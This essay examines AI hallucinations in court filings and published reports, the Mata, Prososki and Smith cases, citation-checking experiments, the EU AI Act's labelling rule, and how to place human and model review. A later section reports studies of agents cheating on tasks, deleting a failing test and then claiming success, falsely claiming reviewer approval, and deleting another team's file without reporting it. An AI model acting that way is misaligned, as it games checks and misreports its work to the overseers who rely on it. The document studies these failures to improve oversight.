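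Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a false decision. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because of how they behaved after the first questions. Charlotin lists earlier cases from Brazil, Australia and the state of Maine, although lawyers often treat Mata as the first of its kind.

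How much checking is reasonable depends on the tool and the task, according to American Bar Association guidance quoted by the legal data company Vaquill AI. But lawyers who use a specialist tool must still check its output. In United States v. Farris (April 2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, from the legal database Westlaw, and the appeals court warned that even tools from trusted suppliers can make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools that search real documents before answering, though those tools will have changed since.

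### Two Nebraska cases

The Nebraska Supreme Court has applied the duty both where the other side blamed AI and where the lawyer denied using it. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal, one side's brief contained numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations and quotations, which the other side attributed to generative AI. The court struck the brief and dismissed the appeal, although the client had presumably never seen the citations. It also referred the lawyer for discipline. According to Legal AI Governance, a website on state rules, the brief had 57 defective citations and the lawyer was suspended in April 2026. The website quotes the court as holding that a lawyer's obligations are the same "whether using AI or not".

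On 4 December 2026 the same court decided State v. Smith, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two fictitious cases. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer accepted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but could not explain how they had got into the brief. She also said that nobody had used generative AI to write that section. The court removed the two citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not establish where the citations came from.

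Her denial covers only the writing, so somebody may still have used AI for the research, or copied the citations from a person who had. The court didn't need to find out, because the person who files a document has the duty to verify it. This rule is much easier to enforce than one that depends on how a text was written, because the person under suspicion usually holds the records that would show this. The operator of Shambaugh's attacker, for example, deleted the server that might have held them.

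A tracker of AI failures run by the firm Axis Intelligence listed State v. Smith among its documented incidents. According to Newsroom America, the entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's own rules exclude judgments that, like this one, leave the origin of a false citation open, so the entry is unsupported.

### How many cases there are

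*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. He counts court decisions rather than filings, and includes a decision if it discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use remained an unconfirmed allegation, which he calls a judgement call.

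The database omits false citations that nobody notices and those that the parties sort out without a ruling, but some of its entries record only a warning. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI, so the count can't be turned into an error rate. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

In October, Vaquill AI downloaded the data and found 1,492 US entries. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Most of the lawyers' entries don't identify the AI tool. ChatGPT is the most common among those that do, but between 30 and 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

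The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 partway through the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

These figures exaggerate the fall, because some decisions reach the database late. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, and about half of the second quarter's decisions came after 17 May, only about 700 of the added cases were decided in that period. The other 175 or so must be older decisions, and the figures for the latest quarters will presumably grow in the same way.

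The rate at which Charlotin finds cases is a second measure. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* puts it at five or six a day in December 2025. The database totals imply about five a day from mid-May to 10 October 2026 and 3.4 a day over the next six weeks. Some of the fall could be because he searched less, but both measures fell, so the decline is probably real.

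The kinds of errors may also be changing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law (cited in Calvert (2026), *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Opponents and judges are more likely to miss these than a case that doesn't exist, so a falling count could partly mean that errors have become harder to find.

### The Princeton experiment

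In a more pessimistic study from June 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson collected real filings that contained hallucinations, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT. Each model had been the free default in its time. The researchers looked up all the resulting case citations, more than 8,000, in Westlaw and the free database CourtListener. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and reference number belonged to different cases.

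The rate fell from around 25 percent with GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent with the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o. It then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1, and the difference from GPT-4o's August 2024 release was too large to be chance.

If each prompt produced one document, the 8,000 citations were spread over 736 documents (8 × 92), or about 11 per document. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 percent false citations, a document with 11 citations would have about a 53 percent chance of containing at least one false citation (1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹¹). At GPT-4o's rate, the chance would be 13 percent. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures. But Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations into each document, which would raise the figure for GPT-5.1.

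The newer models also cited less famous cases. Courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's output more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. An obscure precedent may suit the argument better, but it takes longer to find and is more likely to be missing from a free database.

If the filer doesn't check that the cited cases exist, the opposing lawyers, the judge's clerks and the judge have to do it. One court called this an "enormous waste of judicial resources". A real case can be confirmed in a moment, but an invented one takes longer because the checker has to keep searching until they are sure it isn't there. People without a lawyer have the hardest time checking their own filings, since commercial databases can charge up to $100 a query.

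The researchers' conclusion that the problem won't correct itself as models improve is too strong. Their prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary legal drafting. Their graph of court cases shows a cumulative count, which can't fall. OpenAI has also replaced every model they tested. It is now on the GPT-6 series and released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Newer models rarely invent citations in short literature reviews, but the rise after GPT-4o is a good reason not to assume the same of briefs until somebody reruns the legal prompts.

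### Checking citations when a brief is filed

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI agents can do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, which they verified by hand. The agents could search CourtListener and the web. This is the percentage of planted or verified errors that two of the agents found in the test portion:

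| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation to a case that doesn't exist | 100 | 93.5 |
| Case name and reference that don't match | 100 | 83.8 |
| Changed words in a quotation | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Claim that the case doesn't support | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Of the passages GPT-5 flagged, only 40.8 percent contained an error, compared with 76.1 percent for Claude Code. Ordinary briefs contain far fewer errors than this test did, so more of the flags would be false alarms. (The agents also found more than ten genuine typing errors that the human authors of the old briefs had missed.)

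Many of the difficulties came from missing data. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup did not find. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. No agent could reliably catch wrong page numbers, because for many cases only the commercial databases have the official numbering. Canada has a free database with fairly complete coverage of recent judgments, so a tribunal there could reasonably tell a litigant that checking a citation takes a simple search.

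*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* suggests that courts screen filings on arrival or just before. This is a good way to catch nonexistent cases. A filer would learn of the problem within minutes, before an opponent had paid a lawyer to search for the case, and the check wouldn't depend on how careful the filer was. It shouldn't reject filings automatically, because it can raise false alarms on real cases. A clerk could ask the filer where the decision can be found. Asking for a copy would be less safe, since the lawyers in *Mata* produced copies of decisions that didn't exist.

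Screening would catch fewer of the other errors. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court held a defence lawyer in contempt over a murder appeal brief that contained invented testimony from invented witnesses (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). A search of case law can't detect invented testimony, which has to be checked against the trial record. Lawyers might also come to treat a pass from the court's software as proof that a brief is sound, which is a form of automation bias.

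### Whether sanctions reduce false filings

Sanctions did not stop the early growth in cases. Langham (2026) counted 11 US cases in the database for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for roughly the first seven months of 2026. In February 2025 a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". AI use grew quickly over the same years, though, so there might have been more cases without the fines.

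Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves avoids part of this difficulty. Only lawyers can lose their licence, so if professional discipline worked, their share of cases should have fallen. Langham's and Vaquill's totals, taken together, show that lawyers account for about 39 percent of US entries both up to the end of 2025 and since then, which suggests that discipline has had little effect. However, Liu and colleagues, who merged several datasets, report that the share from people without a lawyer has risen every year, which would fit a modest effect. Lawyers may also have taken up AI at a different pace from the public, which could affect their share of cases.

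Sanctions don't easily explain the recent fall either. Langham found monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases from 2025 (19 percent) and in 58 of the 668 from 2026 (9 percent). Referrals for discipline fell from 11 to 3 percent. Some of the 2026 cases may still end in a penalty, but courts don't appear to have been punishing a larger share of offenders when the numbers started to drop. Charlotin's explanation, that tools have improved, fits these figures better.

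The fines are also small. In Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers had a dollar figure above $1. The median was $3,000, though at the top of the range the total reached $110,204 in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case. Suppose checking a brief takes five hours that the lawyer could have billed elsewhere at $300 an hour. The check then costs $1,500, so avoiding a $3,000 fine justifies it only if the chance of the fine is above one in two. Nobody knows the actual chance, but it must be far lower. Most of the deterrent therefore has to come from suspensions, lost clients and bad publicity.

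The most telling failures came from lawyers who already knew they were in trouble. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases, according to Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026). In Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the other side pointed out fabricated quotations. The lawyer filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. These lawyers had a very strong reason to check their corrections, and they still didn't do it properly. However, these are a few extreme examples, and databases don't record the briefs that lawyers checked and corrected before filing.

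Courts have been more successful at giving lawyers a reason to be honest afterwards. In Fletcher v. Experian, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility. The Ninth Circuit said something similar in Lnu v. Blanche, where it suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. An early admission at least spares the judge and the other side a long search.

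Some courts now ask for a more specific promise. Florida has changed its rules so that filings must verify that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. Since December 2024, the federal court in Nebraska has required a certificate with every brief, stating either that the authors used no generative AI or that a human signatory verified the text. This wording makes clear what the signer must do, but a lawyer who doesn't read the cases may also sign the certificate without reading it closely. The Fifth Circuit considered a similar rule and decided against it.

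### The EU's label and its exception

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or alter text to disclose this when they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text went through human review or editorial control and an individual or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm, notes that these duties have been binding since 2 August 2026, whether or not a publisher signs the EU's code of practice.

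If the city with the heat pump report is in the EU, it almost certainly has to either label the report as AI-generated or have a person review it. An organisation can take responsibility for the text, so the city can name itself and no individual official has to sign.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* says that signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, approve it as adequate. Signatories that use the exception commit to having appropriate policies for review before publication and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Tech Policy Press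 found the final code far more detailed than the first draft but expects that several parts will need clarifying.

A policy is weak evidence that anyone checked a particular text. Ars Technica and Deloitte both had instructions for handling AI material, and both published invented quotations. A record of who read which version, and which sources they opened, would be much stronger evidence. The article doesn't define how thorough a review has to be. An editor who reads a report once for style might satisfy it, though a regulator or court could decide otherwise.

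The Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros, or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, for failing to label a text that needed a label. This fine doesn't cover factual errors, so a publisher can release an unreviewed report full of invented sources without incurring it, as long as the report is labelled. Other laws, such as those on defamation, may still apply to what the report says. Rule 11 differs because a lawyer can't escape it by admitting that AI wrote the brief.

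Labelling an unreviewed text is honest, and it tells readers to be careful. But a publisher who wants to avoid both the label and a proper review can name a responsible editor and ask for a quick read. This takes less work than checking 140 references, and the result looks the same from the outside. In Mata, Prososki and Leiske, the opposing side had a reason to check the citations, and did. A city's report has no opposing side, and a regulator who suspected a token review would need the city's internal records to prove it.

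The duty is four months old, so it's too early to tell how publishers have responded. An official could read all 15,000 words of the heat pump report in an afternoon without opening any of its sources. The city could then argue that the report needs no label, even though it would still give the installation price as 4,800 euros.

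## Where to place human review, comparing the cases

An official with one afternoon for the heat pump report can't check all of it, so the city has to choose what that person looks at and when. The cases so far differ in where the failure began, who caught it and how early someone could have caught it with little effort.

| Case | Failure | Where it entered | Review that existed | Who caught it | Earliest cheap check |
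|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code experiment | Dangerous command | Planted in a permission prompt | Approval of each command | A second model, far more often than people | Software, before the command runs |
| DELEGATE-52 | Lost or altered content | A few bad edits | None | The benchmark's program | Comparison with the original after each big reorganisation |
| Research agents | Unsupported citations | Notes that combine several pages | Automatic checks at most | Researchers tracing each sentence | The note, with the saved pages open |
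| Scientific papers | Invented references | Drafting, or copying from other papers | Co-authors, moderators, peer reviewers, editors | Later audits | Software, before submission |
| OpenAI's mathematics | Sign error | The argument | No Lean check; others unclear | Not public | Lean, before release |
| Deloitte | Invented books, false court quotation | AI formatting and shortening | The team; the client, for links and page numbers | An academic in the field | A reference check before delivery |
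| Agent's blog post | Personal attack | The agent's draft | None | The victim | Reading it before publication |
| Ars Technica | False quotations | AI extraction of quotations | A policy on labelling AI material | The man misquoted | A search of his blog before publication |
| Mata v. Avianca | Invented decisions | Research with ChatGPT | A signature by a lawyer who had not read them | The court and opposing lawyers | Opening each case before filing |

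In the last four rows, someone other than the writer or publisher caught the failure, and only after the text was released. Most texts never get a reader as knowledgeable or as motivated to check them as these people were.

Most of the checks in the last column come just before release, partly because earlier checks go out of date. Deloitte's team used its AI tools shortly before delivery, so a careful reference check some weeks earlier might have found nothing wrong. Research agents are an exception, because the error often enters in a note and everything the agent builds on that note repeats it.

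### When a check is worth its cost

A review point is worth adding if

*p* × *d* × (cost if found later − cost if fixed now) > cost of the check

where *p* is the chance that an error is present and *d* the chance that the reviewer sees it. Without the check, an error costs the later amount. With it, the reviewer has a chance *d* of catching the error and paying the smaller amount instead, so the left side is the average saving.

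The table applies the rule to the heat pump report. All the numbers are illustrative, and the last three columns are in minutes of work.

| Check | *p* | *d* | Extra cost if found later | Average saving | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan, for a missing topic | 0.20 | 0.80 | 300 | 48 | 15 |
| The diff of one routine edit | 0.02 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Counts and totals after a reorganisation | 0.15 | 0.70 | 60 | 6.3 | 3 |
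| A key price, before release | 0.04 | 0.75 | 600 | 18 | 5 |
| A minor detail, before release | 0.04 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.9 | 5 |

Checking the plan is well worth doing, because adding a topic to an outline takes a few minutes and researching it after the report is finished takes hours. Reading the diff of every routine edit takes five times as much time as it saves. A single edit can still do great damage, as the Microsoft experiment showed, but one comparison of the whole text at the end can find most of it. A big reorganisation is risky enough to deserve its own check.

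Of two claims on the same page, one may be worth checking and the other not. With *p* at 4 percent and *d* at 75 percent, a five-minute check is worthwhile if the error would lead to at least 167 extra minutes of work later (5 ÷ 0.03). A price that goes into the city's budget easily meets that threshold, but the year a manufacturer was founded probably doesn't.

The rule leads to bad decisions if the operator counts only their own losses and leaves out, for example, the harm a false accusation does to a landlord. An error that nobody reports can also do harm, since the city may plan for years with the wrong price.

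The value of *d* falls when the reviewer has many dull checks to do, because the reviewer, like the radar observers, comes to expect nothing wrong. Suppose a reviewer would catch 80 percent of the errors in 20 important claims. If adding 280 minor claims to the list lowers *d* to 50 percent throughout, the reviewer misses half of the errors in the important claims instead of a fifth. Anyone checking a long list should therefore start with the important claims.

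Operators rarely know *d*, but they can estimate it by having two people check the same pages separately. Suppose the first finds eight errors, the second finds six, and four of these are the same. The first person found four of the second person's six, so their *d* is probably about two-thirds, and the pages probably contain about 12 errors. Together they found ten, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because both people tend to miss the hardest errors.

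### Checking 300 claims

Suppose, again for illustration, that the report has 300 checkable claims, 4 percent of them are wrong, and each claim takes five minutes to check. Checking all of them takes 25 hours and covers about 12 errors.

A random sample of 30 claims takes two and a half hours to check. If each claim has a 4 percent chance of being wrong, the sample has a 71 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.96³⁰), so sampling is a good way to find out whether a report has a problem. But the sample has only a 10 percent chance of including a particular disastrous error, such as the false accusation against a landlord.

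Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error they look at. If the reviewer recognises only 75 percent of them (*d* = 75 percent), the figures fall to about 60 and 7.5 percent.

The official could instead check every quotation, every claim about a named person, and every key figure, meaning one that appears in the summary or that a recommendation depends on. The 20 quotations and five claims about landlords take 70 minutes to check, and the 25 key figures take five minutes each, for a total of three and a quarter hours. This is only 45 minutes longer than checking the random sample, and it is certain to include the accusation.

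This leaves 250 unchecked claims, with about ten errors. Checking a random sample of 30 of these would bring the total review time to five and three-quarter hours, just under a quarter of the time for the full check. If three of the 30 are wrong, the 250 probably contain around 25 errors, and the city should check them all or send them back to the agent. A sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if one in ten of the remaining claims were wrong, a sample of 30 would miss every error about 4 percent of the time.

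### How well people check AI output

Estimating *d* for prose requires experiments in which people compare statements with sources. Anthropic's figure for dangerous commands does not apply, because recognising a harmful command is a different task.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 members of the US public to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three short articles on threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30 percent were deliberately wrong. One group could check the answers against the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a simple search program ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the rest saw an explanation written by an AI model.

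| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Wrong answers caught (%) | 74 | 81 | 40 |
| Correct answers rejected (%) | 9 | 16 | 2 |

The last two rows are estimates calculated from the others. Of every 100 answers, about 30 were wrong. People with the AI explanation accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly, so they must have accepted about 18 of the 30 wrong ones.

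Overall accuracy was so similar that the differences could be chance, but people caught only about half as many errors with the AI explanation as with the paragraphs. They were just as confident in their judgements.

Part of this effect comes from the study's design. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But the explanations came from gpt-oss-20b, the same model that had produced the answers, and the researchers had told it to justify them. For wrong answers it sometimes explained the error instead. A model told to look for errors might have helped participants more. Still, the set-up resembles an operator asking an agent to explain why its own claims are right.

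Paragraphs worked less well for lists and summaries, such as an article's main finding. On these, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They also seemed more accurate than people with paragraphs, though that difference could be chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on. Linked passages therefore suit single facts, and a reviewer checking a summary should open the whole source.

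If people checked the 300 claims with full articles and did as well as in the experiment, they would catch about nine of the 12 errors but also reject about 26 of the 288 correct claims. With paragraphs, they would catch about ten errors and reject about 46 correct claims. A reviewer should therefore check the source again before changing anything, or the review may introduce more errors than it removes.

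It is hard to predict whether *d* would be higher or lower for a real report. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had apparently not used the material supplied, and a busy official may never open a source at all. Errors are also rarer in most reports than in the experiment, which makes them easier to overlook. But participants earned about $12 an hour and had no stake in the result, so a reviewer with a stake might catch more. At 46 seconds per answer, checking 300 claims would take just under four hours, but the experiment used short news articles written for the public, and technical reports take longer.

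Highlighting can also help reviewers. In *HoT* (2025), people verified AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems faster when highlights marked the facts the model had used. Earlier research cited in the paper found that good highlights save time and effort but poor ones make people less accurate. If the agent that misread a survey also chooses which lines to highlight, it may direct the reviewer to the passage it misread and away from the sentence that limits the survey to homeowners.

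There is less evidence on whether expertise helps reviewers. Irons and colleagues suspect that professionals would be less inclined to accept an AI explanation, but they did not test any. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study from May 2026 in which first-year medical students used AI drafts to revise their own clinical notes. The notes were generally as good as before, although the AI drafts often left out important details, such as how long a patient had been having symptoms. Omissions were probably easier for the students to see because they had already written their own notes. Even a medical expert who receives only the AI draft lacks that advantage.

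Axios also cites research from March 2026 which found that service workers fail to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors. Motivation may therefore matter as much as skill. If so, an operator who looks at what reviewers found, and occasionally repeats one of their checks, may improve *d* with less effort than any display tool would take.

### Review by a second model

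A second model can compare all 300 claims with their sources overnight, and it checks the last claim the same way as the first. How reliably it catches errors depends heavily on its instructions and on the kind of error.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, as reviewers of scientific papers that contained errors. They caught 12.1 percent of the errors when simply asked for a review, and 22.2 percent when the prompt also told them to verify the content. Given only the text, Pixtral-Large found 67 percent of the invalid statistical claims, while Qwen2.5-VL found 1 percent of the numbers that contradicted each other. Neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a rise reported as a fall.

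Current models would do better, but they would probably also benefit from a more specific prompt. GPT-5 did far better in the test of legal citations, where it had search tools and a narrower task. A second model should therefore receive one sentence and one source at a time. The prompt should ask whether the source states this figure for this group of people, since a general request to review the report tends to produce a general answer.

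The second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a person catches 75 percent of errors and a model catches 80 percent. If their misses are unrelated, only 5 percent of errors get past both (0.25 × 0.20). If the person also misses everything the model misses, 20 percent get past both. The same calculation applies when a model checks another model's text, but the overlap is likely to be larger. If the writing model mistook a survey of homeowners for a survey of all households, another copy of it may well make the same mistake.

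AI judges also prefer their own output, and this preference has become stronger in newer models. Queen and Zou found that newer models are also more likely to praise whatever the user seems to like, so an operator who asks a model for a second opinion shouldn't mention being pleased with the report.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured the preference on medical questions. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked them. Every judge did this, including those whose answers ranked among the worst. Neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained the preference, so removing the author's name would not solve the problem.

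The bias was too small to hide large differences. Claude Opus 5 came first in 69.3 percent of the judgements, and two Qwen models were clearly last. But the five models in between had similar average ranks, from 3.37 to 4.62. A shift of 1.22 positions could move a model almost from one end of that group to the other, so a judge's opinion is least reliable when the texts are of similar quality.

Other research suggests the problem may be smaller. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) used questions with verifiable answers and found that the models that answered best were also the most accurate judges. A strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data on how models choose between texts and found a general preference for text by models, with no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. If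 that is right, switching to another developer's model removes little of the bias. Yet Queen and Zou found that models' preference for AI-written abstracts had faded and, on the fitted trend, reversed.

These studies measure which text a judge prefers, so we can't infer from them how often a model overlooks a wrong price in its own report when it can check the report against the source. Using a different developer's model for the check is still worth doing, because it costs almost nothing and may reduce shared errors.

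The results from Irons and colleagues suggest a better division of work. The model finds the passages and lists claims that may be wrong, without arguing for or against them, and the reviewer decides from the source. If the model also gives a verdict, the reviewer should see it only after reaching their own. Otherwise the two checks aren't independent, and the reviewer may approve the model's mistakes.

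### The agent's own report of its work

Asking the agent whether it verified its sources is the easiest check, but its answer is weak evidence, as tests from 2026 show.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

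The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. At the other end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The results are imprecise (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent), so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the best and the worst is far too large to be noise.

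In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An operator who saw only that the task was complete and the space was free would have had no reason to investigate.

Gray Swan did not test writing, so its rates don't measure the share of false statements in a report. A model that rarely cheats at managing files may still misread a survey. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself. Operators can conclude from the results that some agents produce the appearance of a finished task without doing the task properly, and that the choice of model makes a large difference.

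Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at agents' statements more directly, using about 8,600 real coding sessions. One behaviour in the study was overselling, where an agent presents its work as more complete or better verified than the record supports. In one session, the agent deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then announced that it had converted the set of tests. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their changes.

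An AI judge found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of the public sessions and 0.1 percent of those from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, so these rates exclude milder cases. An operator who runs 50 sessions has a 60 percent chance of at least one severe case at the 1.8 percent rate, and a 5 percent chance at the 0.1 percent rate. The gap suggests that the rate depends a lot on who uses the agents and for what.

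Asking the agent to reconsider doesn't help much. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions during security tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when asked about it afterwards, they said the cheating was wrong less than half the time. Challenging the agent's output may be worse. In a Harvard study described by Axios, consultants challenged a model's output and it responded with flattery and other forms of persuasion.

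All of this evidence comes from coding and security work, and agents may behave better or worse when they write reports. An operator doesn't need to know which, because comparing the heat pump report's sources with the agent's log would reveal the nine that the agent never opened.

### Fewer checks or more

Axios points out that checking an agent's work can take as much time as the agent saved. This is a stronger argument for fewer checks on short texts than on long ones. A person who could write a one-page memo in an hour gains little by spending 50 minutes checking an agent's version. But even a full 25-hour check of a 15,000-word report takes much less time than the several weeks a person might need to research and write it.

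Errors are also becoming rarer, so many checks that saved time with the models of 2025 no longer do. If *p* falls from 4 to 1 percent, a five-minute check saves time only when finding the error late would add 11 hours or more of work, up from just under three.

But *d* can fall along with *p*, and the remaining errors tend to be harder to see. An operator who stops checking also stops learning how often the agent is wrong, and so can't test the belief that *p* is low. This is a good reason to keep sampling even when reviewers repeatedly find no errors.

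The best argument for more checks is that errors can harm people other than the operator. Deloitte repaid part of its fee, but welfare recipients would have suffered from a wrong account of the law. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh apparently lost nothing. People who save time by not checking will tend to check too little when others suffer from the errors, so clients, courts and regulators have good reason to demand more checks than the operator would choose.

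These arguments mostly apply to different stages. The argument about time and attention is strongest against approving every search and edit, because a reviewer then spends hours on steps that rarely matter. The argument about harm to others is strongest for reviewing the text that reaches them. An operator can accept both by dropping most approvals during the writing and using part of the time saved to review the text before release.

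### Three texts

**Internal notes.** Suppose a team asks an agent to summarise ten reports before a meeting. Colleagues can question the notes, and most errors take a few minutes to correct, so checking each claim isn't worth the time. But somebody should check the source of any figure behind a decision, such as a price of 4,800 euros that would lead the team to choose a supplier. The notes should also carry a label saying that nobody has reviewed them, because colleagues may later copy passages into a text for the public and assume that somebody has already checked them. Those passages then need the same checks as the rest of that text.

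Thousands of people may read a **public reference article**, and some will copy its errors into other texts. The operator should first approve the plan, which takes 15 minutes. While the agent writes, software can confirm that each source exists and that the agent opened it. After any reorganisation, a program should compare the names, numbers, quotations and citations with those in the previous version. Nobody needs to approve individual edits.

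Most of the human effort should go into the release check of the final version. One person checks every quotation, key number and claim about a named person, and then a random sample of 30 other claims. Someone who knows the subject should also read the whole article once, because a claim-by-claim check doesn't reveal omissions or missing credit. After publication, readers need a monitored address for corrections. When the agent updates the article, the reviewer can check only what changed since the last version a person approved, as long as the changes don't affect conclusions elsewhere.

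**A legal or medical document.** A single error can lose a client's case or harm a patient's health, often before anyone finds it. Almost any check that takes minutes is therefore worth doing, and reviewers should not rely on sampling. In a court brief, the lawyer who signs should open every cited decision, compare every quotation and check factual statements against the record. At ten minutes per citation, a brief with 11 citations takes under two hours. A second lawyer should separately check the few points on which the case depends. If each lawyer catches 75 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, about 6 percent of errors get past both.

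Medical notes need an additional step to catch omissions. A clinician can confirm that every sentence of an AI draft is true and still not notice that the duration of the symptoms is missing. Before opening the draft, the clinician should write down the few facts the next doctor will need, such as the diagnosis, the drugs and doses, any allergies and how long the symptoms have lasted, and then look for each of them. The person who saw the patient should do this the same day, while they still remember what the patient said. If the agent edits the note after that, the clinician has to compare the doses again before signing.
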